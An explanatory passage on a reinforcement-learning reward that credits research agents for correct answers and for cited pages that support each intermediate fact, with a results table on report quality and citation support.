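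Suppose the question is which river runs through the birthplace of the author of a certain novel. Before training, a language model splits the question into facts to establish: who wrote the novel, where that person was born, and which river runs through the town. The agent gets credit for a fact only if

1. its answer names the people, places or things involved,
2. the pages it cites support the fact, and
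3. the fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt earns

reward = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *c* × (*s* / *s*ₘₐₓ)

Here *c* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, *s* is the share of facts that received credit, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest value of *s* among the eight attempts. A correct answer with evidence for two of the three facts gets 0.9 if another attempt had evidence for all three. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its citations. When Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for evidence, a smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

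They trained the agents on 2,234 artificial questions with short answers, then tested them on DeepResearch Bench, a very different task that requires open-ended reports. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter agent. The last two columns come from a separate test on BrowseComp questions that all three versions could answer, with about ten facts per question.

| Training | Report quality | Facts supported by cited pages | Pages cited |
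|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 39.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Reward for answers and evidence | 42.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Report quality rose by 4.5 points in total. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it by 1.8, so the citation reward accounts for about 2.7.

The quality score is Gemini 2.5 Pro's grade of the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions, so it does not measure citation support. This matters because rewarding only correct answers (the middle row) improved the reports' quality while the number of supported facts on BrowseComp fell.

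The evidence reward raised the number of supported facts, but this was tested on short-answer questions like those in training, with the same kind of measure that the reward used. Zhang and colleagues don't report results from DeepResearch Bench's separate test of citation accuracy, so we don't know whether the better reports also had better citations.
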